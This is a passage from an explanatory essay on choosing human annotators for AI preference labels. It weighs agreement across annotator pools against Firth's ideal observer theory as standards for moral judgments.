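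Another approach is to keep only the judgments on which different annotator pools agree. Some common ground exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on relativism cites versions of the Golden Rule in several traditions, and prohibitions on lying, stealing and killing in many societies. In PRISM, nearly everyone wanted factual responses.

Agreement between annotator pools is strong evidence that a label is right if the pools make independent mistakes. Suppose five pools are each right 80% of the time. All five are right on about 33% of questions and all five are wrong on only 0.03%, so a unanimous verdict is right 99.9% of the time. But if something misleads all five pools on one question in ten, and they are as accurate and independent as before on the rest, a unanimous verdict is right only about 75% of the time. Five pools recruited from the same platform and given the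 same instructions might easily be misled together in this way.

The method also helps little with the questions where the choice of annotators matters most. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, only about 15% of responses had unanimous ratings. Agreement can also be an artifact of wording. Warriors and pacifists, for example, may both value courage but disagree about which actions are courageous. This is less of a problem for preference labels because annotators compare specific responses, but they also disagree more about specific responses.

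Someone has to choose the pools as well. If people who enjoy cruelty count as one of the five, the pools no longer agree that mocking the boy is wrong. Defenders of cross-pool agreement can reply that it was only meant to include people who are reasonable and well informed. They may also argue that the agreement comes from needs all humans share, which Wong and the philosopher David Copp both use to explain why acceptable moralities overlap. But a developer who excludes unreasonable people is relying on an idea of what a good judge is like, as well as on agreement.

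### Asking an ideal judge

Philosophers have tried to describe that judge. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith proposed that we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. In 1952, Roderick Firth developed a more exact version, in which calling an act right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary on the website of the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can perceive or imagine everything vividly, has no personal stake or distorting passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal.

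This standard would stay the same whoever did the labeling. If every ideal observer would condemn mocking the boy, the cruel pool is wrong, even though the standard consists in somebody's reactions. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory partly because it explains how people can really disagree. On that theory, two people who argue about the mockery are making incompatible claims about the same observer. If one meant only "wrong for us" and the other "right for them", both could be correct, so they would not be disagreeing.

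Firth's description still contains choices. Someone has to decide that lacking strong passions makes a judge better, although compassion or anger might help a judge notice an injustice. "Normal in all other respects" also means normal relative to some population of humans. Defenders can answer that these traits aren't arbitrary, because we already distrust judges who are ignorant, biased or inconsistent. Firth required knowledge of nonmoral facts only, since the definition would be circular if the observer had to know the moral facts.

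Two ideal observers might also disagree, even if both met every requirement, because one gave more weight to family and the other to independence. On Firth's definition, the advice about the mother's move would then be neither right nor wrong, since each term requires all ideal observers to react in the same way. A defender could accept that some questions have no answer, or argue that observers with complete knowledge would not disagree. Nobody can test the second reply, because we can hardly imagine knowing everything, let alone how we would then feel.

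Developers can't recruit ideal observers, but they could bring ordinary annotators a little closer to that ideal by having them read reliable information before choosing, take more time, and judge the same case again with the people's roles reversed. The developer would still be choosing the information and the conditions. But if 65% of both northern and southern annotators chose A after reading the same evidence, instead of 70% and 40% respectively, the score for that comparison would no longer depend on how many of each group the developer had recruited. That would be useful whether the evidence had corrected a bias or changed an attitude.
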